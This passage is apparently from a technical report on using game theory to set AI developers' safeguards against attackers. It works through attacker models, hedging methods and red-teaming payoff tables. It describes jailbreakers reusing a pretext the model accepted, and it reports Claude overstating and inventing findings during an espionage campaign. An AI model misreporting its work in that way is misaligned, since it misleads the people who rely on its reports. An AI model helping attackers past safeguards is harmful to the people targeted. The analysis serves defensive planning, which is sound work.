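Suppose the developer has split its scrutiny evenly, which makes fraud worth 1.5 more to the attacker than severe harm. It has recorded 100 attacks, 82 of them fraud. Setting the odds of 82 to 18 equal to e^(1.5λ) gives λ ≈ 1.01. With only ten attacks, eight of them fraud, the estimate is 0.92, but any value from about 0 to 2 is compatible with the record. If all ten are fraud, the estimate is infinite, because a larger λ always makes such a record more likely. A developer that believed this estimate would move to x = 1/3 and lose 4.0 per attack if the true λ were 1.

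λ also has units. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, point out that it is measured in inverse payoffs, so doubling all the numbers in the attacker's payoff table halves it. An estimate from one game says nothing about another until the analyst puts both on the same scale. On a scale where the attacker's gains run from 0 to 1, the λ of 1 in the two-route example becomes 6. Wu and colleagues cite experiments with values from 4 to 16 on that scale, so the example's attacker is about as careful as an ordinary experimental subject.

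Any error about what the attacker wants also distorts the estimate of λ. An attacker who cares little about money will commit fraud less consistently, and a developer that overestimates his greed will mistake this for carelessness. Observing his replies to several different splits helps the developer tell weak motives from carelessness. In the two-route example, the logarithm of his odds is a straight line in x, so two splits determine it. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if the defender has m pure strategies and λ is known, the attacker's replies to m suitably different mixed strategies reveal how much he prefers each attack to the others. An attacker's mistakes are therefore useful to the defender, because a perfectly rational attacker would reveal only which attack he likes best.

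The proof assumes that the defender sees the attacker's exact probabilities. A defender who sees only individual attacks needs more observations, though still far fewer than earlier work needed in the worst case for a perfectly rational attacker. But a developer can hardly weaken its protection against severe harm for a month to see what people do, so much of this evidence has to come from red-teaming.

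Estimation is harder when both players make mistakes, because each player's payoffs depend on the other's noisy choices. A common shortcut is to plug in the observed frequencies of the other player's choices and treat each player's problem separately. Bland and Turocy find that this can give misleading results, especially in games where the players randomise. A developer that has committed to a known x avoids this problem.

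Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, raise a more basic objection. Unless the analyst adds assumptions about the errors, a quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in any game of this kind. A good fit is therefore evidence only for the particular form of error, such as logit. The logit form has the known fault of treating attacks as unrelated options, so its predictions depend on how the analyst lists them. If the developer lists fraud as two near-identical variants, the predicted chance of severe harm at x = 0.55 falls from 12.5% to 6.6%, even though the attacker has not changed. People can word the same request to a language model in countless ways, so a developer would have to group attacks into families to get meaningful predictions from the formula.

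### Anchoring and rules of thumb

Attackers can also misjudge the defence itself. Psychologists have found that people who know little about a set of probabilities tend to treat them as equal, and move away from that assumption slowly. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, build this anchoring into a security game. In the two-route example, the attacker would act on

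x′ = α·½ + (1−α)·x

instead of the true x. He has α = 1 if he has learned nothing about the defence and α = 0 if he knows it exactly.

A developer can exploit this. If α = ½ and the attacker is otherwise rational, he still commits fraud when the developer puts five-sixths of its scrutiny on fraud, and the developer loses only 0.67. With α = 1, the developer could leave route A unguarded and lose nothing. That would be reckless, because it would lose 10 to the first attacker who discovered the gap, and he could tell the others.

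Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, change another part of the model. They doubt that people multiply probabilities by payoffs at all. Their attacker adds up a rough score for each target,

w₁ × (chance that a guard is there) + w₂ × (reward) + w₃ × (penalty),

and the logit formula then uses this score in place of the expected gain. They estimated the weights from 33 people's choices as −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15, with rewards and penalties of up to 10 points. By these figures, ten percentage points more protection put people off a target as much as a cut of 2.7 points in the reward. People paid far more attention to the chance of being caught than to the size of the penalty.

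Nguyen and colleagues tested both models on 100 other sets of rewards and penalties. Ordinary quantal response predicted a spread of choices that was statistically compatible with what people did in 8% of the sets, while the other model did so in 51%. Adding the defender's payoffs to the score made the fit slightly worse.

### Experiments with human attackers

Most of the evidence comes from a single computer game in which three guards protect eight doors, modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Participants choose a door and receive its reward if it is unguarded or its penalty if it is guarded. They know the payoffs for both sides and, in most versions, the exact probability that each door is guarded.

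In the 2010 experiments, 218 people played 2,960 games. The main group, engineering students, received $8 plus or minus 15 cents per point and earned $13.09 on average. Pita and colleagues were testing COBRA, a method that combines anchoring with a margin for error. The defender assumes that the attacker might choose any option within ε of what looks best to him, and prepares for the most harmful of those options. In the two-route example without anchoring, ε = 1 gives x = 0.44, which is just enough to take severe harm out of that range.

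The solver then used to schedule checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, COBRA's main competitor, assumed a perfectly rational attacker. In the first of four payoff tables, when participants could see the guards' probabilities, that solver's strategy lost the guards an average of 2.19 points per game, while one version of COBRA lost 0.33. Even simple maximin did better than the solver in this case. Only one participant in eight made the choice the solver predicted or one at least as good for the guards.

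In the third payoff table, where mistakes by the attacker hurt the guards least, the airport solver beat COBRA and every other method when participants knew the probabilities. A later trial of COBRA with a different α scored slightly better, at −1.35 against −1.50. The anchoring theory also had mixed success. Among participants who saw nothing of the guards' behaviour, α = 1 worked best in all four tables, as the theory predicts. For those who knew the exact probabilities, the theory predicts α = 0, but intermediate values worked better in three of the four tables. Pita and colleagues suggest that people struggle to reason about complicated strategies. Another reading is that α had come to control how predictable the defence was, with no firm connection to what anybody believed.

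Yang and colleagues then tried quantal response on workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They estimated λ as 0.76 from the earlier data and 0.55 from 80 new participants, and tested both values with at least 80 people per game. The quantal strategies did significantly better than maximin in all seven payoff tables and significantly better than COBRA in five. The differences from COBRA in the other two were not significant. Preparing for the worst case was therefore too cautious against ordinary people playing for small sums.

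### Limiting losses without a model

The next method to take the lead, MATCH, doesn't model the attacker's errors. Pita, John and colleagues introduced it in 2012 in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*. They objected that COBRA has a hard cut-off, since a choice just outside ε can do unlimited damage, and that quantal response needs a good estimate of λ. MATCH assumes that the attacker will probably make his best choice, but if he doesn't, it limits the defender's extra loss to β times the amount he gives up by deviating.

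In the two-route example, an attacker who switches from fraud to severe harm gives up 9x−3, and the developer loses an extra 10(1−x) − 4x. With β = 1, these are equal at x = 13/23, or about 0.57. The developer then loses 2.26 from fraud and 4.35 from severe harm, and the difference of 2.09 is also what the attacker gives up by switching. Setting β to 0 gives minimax, and a very large β gives x = 1/3. Against a quantal attacker with λ = 1, the β = 1 defence loses 2.49, the same to two decimal places as the defence designed for that attacker, even though it is calculated without λ.

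The agreement is partly luck, but MATCH also did well against people. The researchers had 363 Mechanical Turk workers play 8,823 games, paying them $1.50 plus 15 cents a point on a sample of their games. They discarded the games of anyone who missed two obviously good targets. Across 100 new payoff tables, MATCH did significantly better than quantal response in 42 and significantly worse in 6.

A badly chosen λ could have explained MATCH's wins, so the researchers refitted λ for 15 of the tables where MATCH had won. The new estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, although all the tables used the same payoff scale. If λ measured a stable trait of the attackers, it should not vary so much between tables. Even with the refitted values, MATCH was significantly better in 8 of the 15 tables and never significantly worse.

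Nguyen and colleagues answered with their rough-score model, in experiments where 547 people played 11,102 games. They also tested it on 27 current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit, as stand-ins for professional attackers. The table counts payoff tables, and a win is a statistically significant difference:

| Comparison | Participants | First method wins | No clear difference | Second method wins |
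| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATCH and quantal response | Online workers | 42 | 52 | 6 |
| Rough-score model and MATCH | Online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Rough-score model and MATCH | Intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Rough-score model and MATCH, 24 targets, old weights | Online workers | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Rough-score model and MATCH, 24 targets, new weights | Online workers | 11 | 10 | 1 |

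The experts were somewhat more rational than the online workers, with a λ of 0.91 against 0.77, but still far from perfectly rational. Against them, the rough-score model beat a strategy built for a rational attacker in all 22 tables, and the difference was significant in 19. But its lead over MATCH shrank when the weights came from a different group of people or a smaller game, and grew again after the researchers refitted the weights to 388 choices in the larger game. MATCH also nearly caught up when they gave it the same rough scores and a carefully chosen β, with the rough-score model winning only 5 tables to 3.

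A model of the attacker is valuable when it is built from data on similar people in a similar game. A defence based on a poor model can do worse than one that sets a sensible limit on losses. Defences that assumed perfectly rational attackers did worst overall, even against professionals.

### A 2026 test with the wrong attacker model

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, studied what happens when the defender gets λ wrong. In their game, a defender plants decoys in a computer network and an attacker picks one machine to break into. They computed quantal Stackelberg strategies for six assumed values of λ from 0.5 to 50, and tested each strategy against attackers with each of those values. With two networks and two ways of scoring the machines' vulnerabilities, this gave 144 combinations, and the quantal strategy beat the ordinary Stackelberg commitment in all of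 them.

The reason is the tie problem from the two-route example. In one of the larger networks, the ordinary commitment left five machines equally attractive and relied on the attacker choosing one that suited the defender. Simulated attackers spread their attacks over all five. The quantal strategy protected almost the same machines in almost the same proportions, but allowed for this spread. Rahman and colleagues had expected it to win by protecting more machines, but report that it mostly did not win that way.

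The gains in that network were tiny, from 0.03 to 0.49 points on losses of about 77. With an older scoring system, the tied machines differed much more in value to the defender, and the ordinary commitment lost roughly 17 points more than calculated. A separate series of 25 variations in rewards and costs produced relative gains of 46% to 175%. The authors put more weight on the consistency of the result than on its size.

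They also tested a strategy designed for λ = 2 against attackers who don't follow the logit formula. It beat the ordinary commitment against 12 of 18 attackers, including some with a different type of random error and some who settled for any target that was good enough. It did slightly worse, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against four attackers who fixed on a single best target instead of spreading themselves over the tied ones. Three of these four also picked a target at random 10%, 25% or 50% of the time. Against the other two attackers, the difference was too small to count either way. As in the two-route example, the most damaging attacker was moderately confused, with λ near 0.5.

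All these attackers were simulated. Each attacked once and did not learn, and their λ values came partly from experiments on physical security. The study is good evidence against relying on exact ties, but much weaker evidence about how real intruders choose.

### How far this carries over to AI

People who attack AI systems are in a different position from the participants in these experiments. A participant chose once among eight doors, knowing the exact payoffs and usually the exact probabilities. Someone attacking a language model can write any prompt, sees only the replies, and can try again within seconds.

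Repeated attempts change the result even if the attacker learns nothing from them. At x = 0.55, the quantal attacker with λ = 1 chooses severe harm in 12.5% of his attempts, and 45% of those succeed. If he makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one causes severe harm is about 44%. A persistent attacker also learns from failure, so his later attempts will probably be more effective than this calculation assumes.

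The experiments also judged each defence by its average result, and the participants had a few dollars at stake. An average over 40 students can't show how well a defence would work against the one person in a million who badly wants to cause severe harm.

Developers' threat reports give more direct evidence. Google's threat intelligence team reported in January 2025 that it had seen no original or persistent attempts by government-backed groups to defeat the safeguards of its Gemini model. The groups copied publicly available jailbreaks, reworded their requests or sent them again, without success. This looks like a low λ. In November 2025, the same team described a group that found a pretext the model accepted and kept using it for other requests, which a quantal attacker who draws a new strategy each time would not do.

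These reports cover only the attackers whom developers catch, and careless attackers are easier to catch. So a developer that estimated λ from its banned accounts would probably get too low a value.

λ also depends on which attacks other people have published, not only on a person's own skill. An expert may need weeks to find a new way past a model's safeguards, which a beginner can then copy in a minute. Once somebody publishes a working attack, thousands of people who could never have found it will choose it, and together they behave like one attacker with a high λ. The logit formula predicts a spread of different mistakes, but these people's choices are no longer independent, because those who share a tool make the same choice at the same time. Anchoring can disappear in a similar way when one person's discovery of an unguarded route becomes common knowledge.

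AI assistance has a similar effect on people who lack technical skill. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used its Claude model in a data-theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. Another was selling ransomware that he seemed unable to write without the model's help. In November 2025 the company described an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, mostly with standard, freely available tools, but it overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. Models have improved a great deal since. If OpenAI is right that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws without step-by-step guidance, a beginner with unrestricted access to such a model would no longer attack like a beginner.

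In the two-route example, better tools can make the attacker choose more reliably or make an attack more rewarding. If they only make him more reliable, raising λ from 1 to 10, then at x = 0.55 he commits fraud almost every time and the developer's expected loss falls from 2.49 to 2.20. If they raise the value of success on route A from 3 to 8, his expected payoff from severe harm becomes 3.6, slightly more than the 3.3 from fraud. At λ = 1 he then chooses severe harm 57% of the time, and the expected loss is 3.52. At λ = 10 he chooses it 95% of the time, and the expected loss of 4.39 is almost as high as if he had wanted severe harm all along.

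## Hedging between an attacker model and the worst case

In the two-route example, a developer puts a third of its scrutiny on severe harm (route A) if it fully trusts its model of a rational attacker, and five-sevenths if it assumes nothing about the attacker. Most real developers are in between, with some idea of what attackers want and good reason to think that idea is partly wrong. Game theorists have developed several ways to use such an idea while limiting the damage if it fails, and the right one depends on what the developer doubts.

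### A rational attacker or a saboteur

A developer may not know whether an attacker wants to benefit himself or to harm the developer. In Ganzfried's safe equilibrium, the attacker does whatever leaves the developer worst off with probability ε, and does what is best for himself with probability 1−ε. The developer plays a best reply to this mixture. At ε = 0 the result is a Nash equilibrium, and at ε = 1 the developer plays its minimax strategy. The full definition also lets the attacker doubt the developer's rationality, but a developer choosing its own safeguards would normally leave that out.

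Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium exists for every ε by splitting each player into a selfish half and a spiteful half, then applying Nash's existence theorem to the resulting four-player game. Finding a safe equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game. His exact algorithm can still solve small games. It took under a second on average for two players with 20 options each, but almost eight minutes for three players with five options each.

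His example of a defender who guards one of three targets has these payoffs, with the defender's first:

| | Attack on 1 | Attack on 2 | Attack on 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guard 1 | 4, −3 | −1, 1 | −7, 2 |
| Guard 2 | −5, 5 | 2, −1 | −1, 4 |
| Guard 3 | −9, 1 | −1, 8 | 9, −4 |

The defence changes twice as ε grows:

| Probability of a saboteur | Guard probabilities for targets 1, 2, 3 | Defender's worst expected payoff |
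| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.314 | 31%, 47%, 22% (Nash) | −3.06 |
| 0.314 to 0.569 | 44%, 37%, 19% | −1.77 |
| Above 0.569 | 61%, 1%, 37% (maximin) | −0.96 |

These thresholds follow from the defender's own payoffs. She is willing to randomise over all three targets only if 31% of attacks fall on target 1, 43% on target 2 and 25% on target 3. Against the Nash mix, a saboteur always attacks target 1, and a rational attacker, who likes all three targets equally, supplies the remaining attacks. Once saboteurs make up more than 31% of attackers, target 1 is attacked too often for her to keep using the Nash mix. She then needs a mix that makes targets 1 and 3 equally attractive to a saboteur. Above 57%, the share of saboteurs exceeds the combined share of attacks needed on targets 1 and 3, so she has to make all three targets equally bad for herself, which is maximin.

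As long as attacks arrive in those proportions, the defender averages −0.96 with any of the three defences. Maximin guarantees her −0.96 even if the proportions change. As in Aumann and Maschler's puzzle, if the attacker cannot observe her strategy, she gains nothing in equilibrium by being less cautious than maximin.

A developer that commits first does have something to gain, because it can steer a rational attacker towards fraud (route B). In the two-route example, for any x between 1/3 and 5/7, a rational attacker commits fraud and a saboteur causes severe harm. The developer's average loss is

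ε·10(1−x) + (1−ε)·4x = 10ε + (4 − 14ε)x.

If ε is below 2/7, the loss rises with x, so the best choice is x = 1/3. Above 2/7, the loss falls with x and the best choice is x = 5/7. When one attacker in ten is a saboteur, the average loss is 1.87 at x = 1/3 and 2.86 at x = 5/7. At three in ten, the average loss at x = 1/3 is 2.93, slightly more than at x = 5/7.

The commitment version is also easier to compute, because it requires solving only one linear program for each attack the rational attacker might prefer. But the jump is awkward in practice, because a developer that revised its estimate of ε from 28% to 29% would have to more than double its scrutiny of severe harm.

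### A fitted model that may be wrong

A developer may have fitted a model to a record of attacks. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced the restricted Nash response for this situation. It assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and is free to play his best reply with probability 1−p. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) explains how to compute the response in a zero-sum game. The developer adds a chance move at the start that decides which kind of opponent is playing, reveals the result only to the opponent, and finds a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. The free opponent exploits the developer's reliance on the model, so the resulting strategy differs from a best reply to a fixed blend of the model and his equilibrium strategy in the original game.

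Suppose the developer's record shows 18% of attacks on route A (severe harm) and 82% on route B (fraud). If the developer assumes attackers will keep to these proportions, its best reply is to put all its scrutiny on fraud, for an average loss of 1.8. If the assumption is wrong, it can lose 10. If it instead trusts the record with probability p and otherwise expects a saboteur, it should stay at x = 5/7 until p reaches about 87%, and above that drop all scrutiny of severe harm. That is a lot of trust to place in the record, because it came from an even split of scrutiny and nobody knows whether attackers would keep to the same proportions once route A was unguarded.

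In games with more decisions, partly trusting the attacker model can capture much of the benefit with little of the risk. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured this in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game that researchers use for testing. Against one opponent who deviated slightly from equilibrium in many places, a response with p = 0.5 captured 46% of the profit available from a full best response. Its exploitability, the amount by which its worst result falls short of the minimax value, was 6% of the full best response's.

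A cruder hedge is to toss a weighted coin to choose between the equilibrium strategy and the best response to the model, but this performs much worse. With the same opponent estimates and the same p, Li and Huang found an exploitability of 2.04 for the coin toss and 0.15 for the restricted response. The coin toss leaves all the best response's weaknesses in place and only reduces how often it is played. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) reports a similar difference in zero-sum games, where a restricted response to a quantal opponent was significantly less exploitable than other strategies built for such opponents.

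The developer can also set the limit directly. A strategy is ε-safe if its worst expected payoff is within ε of the most the player can guarantee, where ε is an amount of payoff, not a probability. An ε-safe best response is the best reply to the model among ε-safe strategies. In zero-sum games, every restricted Nash response is also the best reply under some such limit, but setting a limit can produce compromises that varying the probability would miss.

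In the two-route example, suppose the developer requires that its expected loss never exceed 4. Then 10(1−x) ≤ 4, so x must be at least 0.6. At x = 0.6, a rational attacker commits fraud and the developer's expected loss is 2.4. More generally, for any cap C from 2.86 to 6.67, the developer sets x = 1 − C/10 and its expected loss against a rational attacker is 4 − 0.4C. Lowering the cap by 1 therefore raises that loss by 0.4.

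*Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) combines these ideas. The player expects her opponent to follow a prediction with probability w and otherwise to pursue his own interests. She also requires that her worst-case result be no more than r below the payoff she can guarantee. Her strategy can be computed in polynomial time. In a test on a five-move variant of rock-paper-scissors, the chosen strategy jumped abruptly as w changed but moved smoothly with r. For a developer with the record above and a cap of 4, w makes no difference. Less scrutiny of route A is better whether the attacker follows the record or acts rationally, so the cap alone determines x, which is 0.6.

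Damer and Gini also note that a cap fails when the opponent has one move that does severe damage whatever the player does, because the player's guarantee is then so low that almost any strategy satisfies the cap. If attackers had a third option that caused a loss of 8 under every split, the developer's guarantee would be a loss of 8, and even a cap with no extra allowance would permit x = 0.2. The developer should then cap the loss on each route separately, or cap the avoidable part of the loss, as minimax regret does.

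### Small errors in the attacker's choices or payoffs

A developer may be confident that the attacker is roughly rational but unsure of the details. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker may choose any option less than δ worse for him than his best one, and that he picks whichever of these hurts the leader, here the developer, most. Pita and colleagues' COBRA method uses the same idea. Gan and colleagues show that if options exactly δ worse also count, some games have no optimal commitment, because the leader wants to make a certain probability as small as possible without letting it reach zero. With the strict definition, an equilibrium exists in every game for every positive δ.

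In the two-route example, the developer has to make fraud at least δ more attractive than severe harm. That requires 6x − 3(1−x) ≥ δ, so the developer sets x = (3+δ)/9. With δ = 1, this gives the same x = 0.44 as COBRA without anchoring, and the developer loses 1.78. Once δ reaches about 3.43, the solution is the minimax split.

The leader's payoff never rises as δ grows, and it always lies between the maximin payoff and the ordinary Stackelberg payoff. Gan and colleagues also limit how much she can lose by hedging. Let Δ be the largest number such that, for each of the follower's replies, the leader has a strategy that makes that reply better for the follower than every other by at least Δ. If all payoffs are on a scale from 0 to 1 and δ is below Δ, hedging lowers her payoff by at most δ/Δ. This bound can be loose. In the two-route example with δ = 1, the bound on the extra loss is 3.33,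 but the true extra loss is 0.44.

A leader can't always get close to the robust solution by using the better of the ordinary commitment and the maximin strategy. Gan and colleagues construct a game where both fall short of it by at least a quarter of the payoff scale. Even a close approximation of the robust solution is NP-hard to compute. The number of linear programs the exact method solves grows roughly as 2ⁿ for n attacks, so it is practical for ten families of attack but not for individual prompts.

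The developer may instead doubt its figures for the attacker's payoffs. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2018) let each payoff lie anywhere in an interval and choose the commitment that does best under the payoffs in those intervals that are worst for the developer. If success on route A is worth between 2 and 4 to the attacker, the developer should choose x = 0.4. If success on fraud is also uncertain, between 5 and 7, it should choose x = 0.44, the same as for δ = 1. In this example, misjudging both payoffs by up to 1 is equivalent to facing an attacker who may settle for an option up to 1 worse than its best.

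An attacker model gives no benefit when the intervals for the attacker's payoffs are wide. If fraud is still worth 6 to the attacker but success on A could be worth as much as 15, he might value the two routes in the same ratio as the developer's losses, 10 to 4. The robust answer is then minimax.

Kroer and colleagues designed their method for games with several stages. It uses a mixed-integer program, which can be slow to solve, but the program is about the same size as the one used when payoffs are known. The method also covers attackers who look only a few steps ahead and judge the resulting positions by a rule of thumb that the defender knows only roughly.

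### Assuming only that better attacks are more common

Quantal response needs a value for λ, and the methods above need δ, an interval or a cap. *Monotonic Maximin* (Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) needs none of these. It assumes only that the attacker is at least as likely to choose an attack that is better for him as one that is worse, and equally likely to choose attacks that are worth the same to him. The defender prepares for the most damaging behaviour consistent with this assumption. The assumption holds for every logit attacker, whatever his λ, and for a population of attackers with different values of λ.

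Jiang and colleagues prove that a solution always exists. For any given defence, the attacker who fits the description and is worst for the developer takes the K attacks that are best for him, for some K, and chooses among them with equal probability. In the two-route example, he either always commits fraud, and the developer loses 4x, or he picks a route at random, and the developer loses 5 − 3x on average. The larger of these losses is smallest when they are equal, at x = 5/7. The developer therefore still ends up with the minimax defence here, because with only two attacks, an attacker who picks at random chooses the more harmful one often enough, half the time, to make that defence the best choice.

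The assumption can help when there are three targets. The table gives the defender's payoffs in an example by Jiang and colleagues, in which she has one guard. The last column is derived from their figures.

| Defence | Worst result if better attacks are at least as likely | Worst result against any attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monotonic maximin | −3.65 | −8.81 |
| Stackelberg commitment | −3.80 | −7.47 |
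| Maximin | −4.38 | −4.38 |

Monotonic maximin does 0.73 better than maximin if the assumption holds but 4.43 worse if a saboteur appears, because it guards the third target only 10% of the time. It hedges against clumsy attackers but gives little protection against malicious ones.

In random games with six targets, three guards and unrelated payoffs for the two sides, monotonic maximin gave the defender an average payoff of 0.37 against the worst attacker of this kind. The best quantal strategy gave 0.10, and maximin, MATCH and the Stackelberg commitment all gave about zero. Monotonic maximin is by definition the best defence against such attackers, so the test measures only the size of its lead. The lead shrinks as a game gets closer to zero-sum, and in a zero-sum game monotonic maximin and maximin are the same.

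The exact solution again requires a mixed-integer program. A more cautious version can be solved in polynomial time. It assumes that the attacker is at least as likely to choose its best option as any other, but makes no assumption about how the rest rank in likelihood.

Attackers on AI systems can easily violate even this weak assumption. If somebody publishes a mediocre jailbreak and nobody publishes a better one, most attackers will use the published one. The developer could account for this by subtracting the effort of discovering an attack from its payoff to anyone who has to discover it first. But the developer would then have to estimate that effort, which changes as soon as somebody publishes the attack.

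### Risking only what the attacker has given away

When a game repeats, the player can learn about the opponent and adjust how much she risks. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm proposed a rule for this in 2015. As Milec and colleagues summarise it, the player tracks her profit from the opponent's mistakes and never risks more than that amount. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), an earlier paper had conjectured that nobody could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. Ganzfried and Sandholm found that safe exploitation is possible when the opponent has moves that amount to gifts.

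Suppose the developer faces a long series of attacks by a saboteur, which makes the game zero-sum. With x = 5/7 it loses 2.86 on either route, so neither choice is a gift, and it can never safely depart from minimax. Now add a nuisance attack, such as getting the model to tell rude jokes, which costs the developer 1 whatever it does. A competent saboteur would never use it. If he does, the developer is 1.86 better off than its guarantee, and it adds this amount to a running balance k. In each round it may use any defence whose worst expected loss is at most 2.86 + k. It then updates the balance:

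new k = old k + 2.86 − expected loss in this round.

With k = 1.86, the developer can allow a worst-case loss of 4.71 and lower x to 0.53. If the next attack is fraud, the developer loses 2.11 and the balance grows. If the next attack is severe harm, the developer loses 4.71 and the balance returns to zero, but the average loss over the nuisance attack and the severe one is still 2.86. The balance can never go negative, so the total expected loss never exceeds the minimax guarantee.

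This works well for poker chips, which are interchangeable, but badly for catastrophic losses. After a thousand nuisance attacks, the balance is about 1,857, and the rule would let the developer leave route A completely unguarded while 260 attacks in a row caused severe harm. The gains from the nuisance attacks would offset these losses in the developer's accounts, but they wouldn't compensate the people harmed. Some losses also end the game, through a forced shutdown or worse, leaving no later rounds in which to recover.

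The attacker can also manipulate the balance. Nuisance attempts on a language model take seconds and cost almost nothing, so a patient attacker can make many of them, wait for the developer to relax, and then strike. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, note that existing exploitation methods are often vulnerable to deceptive opponents. Undetected attacks also distort the balance, because a developer that records a successful attack as an ordinary conversation credits itself with a gift when it should have recorded a loss.

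Li and Huang use a fixed allowance for each round instead of a balance. Their program treats a habit of the opponent as real only when the statistics clearly separate it from equilibrium play, with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in the whole session. It then computes a restricted response to those habits. Before playing that response, it calculates the most damaging reply to the complete strategy and discards the strategy if the damage would exceed the allowance. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's profit but cannot make the program exceed the allowance, which did not happen in any of the 36,000 audited hands.

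This is a better pattern for a developer, since it never allows a larger risk because of earlier luck. But the check requires searching all of the opponent's possible replies, which Li and Huang can do in small games. A developer can only red-team a new configuration and record the most damaging attack it finds, and a worse one may exist. The method also needs many observations. In a larger version of Leduc hold'em, short sessions gave the program too little evidence to confirm the habits of many opponents.

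### Choosing ε or a cap without data

In the two-route example, every hedge lies on the line where the loss to a rational attacker equals 4 minus 0.4 times the loss to a saboteur. Each method picks a point on that line based on what the developer says it believes or will tolerate.

| What the developer assumes or requires | x | Loss to a rational attacker | Loss to a saboteur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
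| Attacker is rational, payoffs exactly known | 0.33 | 1.33 | 6.67 |
| Success on A is worth 2 to 4 to him | 0.40 | 1.60 | 6.00 |
| He may settle for an option up to 1 worse | 0.44 | 1.78 | 5.56 |
| Worst expected loss must not exceed 4 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 4.00 |
| More than 2/7 of attackers are saboteurs | 0.71 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Better attacks are at least as likely | 0.71 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe point out in *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games* that real security problems such as wildlife protection may not supply enough data to settle which assumption about the attacker is right. An AI developer about to launch a new system is in the same position.

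Ganzfried lets users set ε according to their beliefs and suggests larger values where lives are at stake, as in national security or driving. That advice risks counting the stakes twice, because the payoffs already include the severity of an attack and ε is supposed to measure only how likely a saboteur is.

A developer can often avoid estimating ε by working out where the decision changes. In the two-route example, the developer only has to judge whether saboteurs make more than 4/(10+4), or about 29%, of attacks. If the severe harm were 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold would be 4/1,004, or about 0.4%. Nobody could confidently rule out that saboteurs make one attack in 250, so for catastrophic harms the cautious defence is better under almost any honest estimate of ε. This estimate should be the share of attacks rather than of attackers. If one attacker in a hundred is a saboteur but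 attacks 50 times as often as each of the others, he makes about a third of all attacks.

If the developer has no idea what ε is, it can apply minimax regret to ε. A developer that knew every attacker was rational would lose 1.33, and one that knew they were all saboteurs would lose 2.86. The regrets at a given x are 4x − 1.33 and 10(1−x) − 2.86. They are equal at x ≈ 0.61, where the developer is 1.09 worse off than it could have been in either case. This is almost the same defence as the one with a cap of 4. Minimax regret gives the developer a reason to compromise, which a single value of ε does only if it is exactly 2/7.

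No rule removes the trade-off. Li, Handina and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* for matching pennies, where a player wins 1 if her coin matches her opponent's and loses 1 if it doesn't. If she acts fully on her belief about him, she misses nothing when it is right, but can end up 2 below what she could have had when it is wrong. If she ignores the belief and tosses her coin, she can fall short by 1 whether or not the belief is right. Between these two strategies, any reduction in her possible shortfall when the belief is right adds the same amount to her possible shortfall when it is wrong. The trade-off was far more favourable in Leduc hold'em, so a developer has to calculate it for its own game.

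A developer can set a cap without estimating the probability that an attacker is a saboteur. It can base the cap on something outside the game, such as the largest loss that its insurer, a regulator or its own safety policy would accept. Before choosing a cap, it should work out the success rates that the cap allows. With a cap of 4, 40% of attacks by route A succeed, and a saboteur who makes ten independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. To reduce that chance to 50%, the developer would need x = 0.93, and its loss from fraud would then be 3.73 per attack.

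No division of the available scrutiny brings the worst expected loss below 2.86. A developer whose policy sets a lower cap has to hire more reviewers, restrict who can use the model, or postpone the release.

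## Estimating the game from red-teaming results

Every method so far assumes the payoff table is known, but a developer has to fill in its own. Red-teaming can show how often attacks get past a defence and how much effort they take. To estimate the harm a successful attack would do and its value to the attacker, which red-teaming cannot measure, the developer depends on specialists in the harm concerned and on records of past attacks.

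### From test results to a payoff table

The developer first lists the defences it could release and the types of attacker it expects. A type combines an aim, a level of skill and a budget, such as a beginner who gives up after an hour or an expert with a week to spare. The red team attacks each defence within each budget and records how often it succeeds. The developer's expected loss per attack is then

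success rate × harm from one success + cost to honest users,

and the attacker's expected gain is

success rate × value of one success to him − cost of his effort.

In the two-route example, the success rate on route A (severe harm) is 1−x, the harm from a successful attack is 10, and the harm to honest users is set to zero. Counting the harm to honest users can change the decision. Suppose a developer can set a filter to loose or strict, and a successful attack does harm of 10. There are 5,000 honest requests for every attack, and each honest request the filter blocks does harm of 0.01. All the numbers are invented.

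| | Loose filter | Strict filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner's success rate | 40% | 5% |
| Expert's success rate | 95% | 85% |
| Share of honest requests blocked | 1% | 5% |
| Cost to honest users per attack | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Total loss if the attacker is a beginner | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Total loss if the attacker is an expert | 10.0 | 11.0 |

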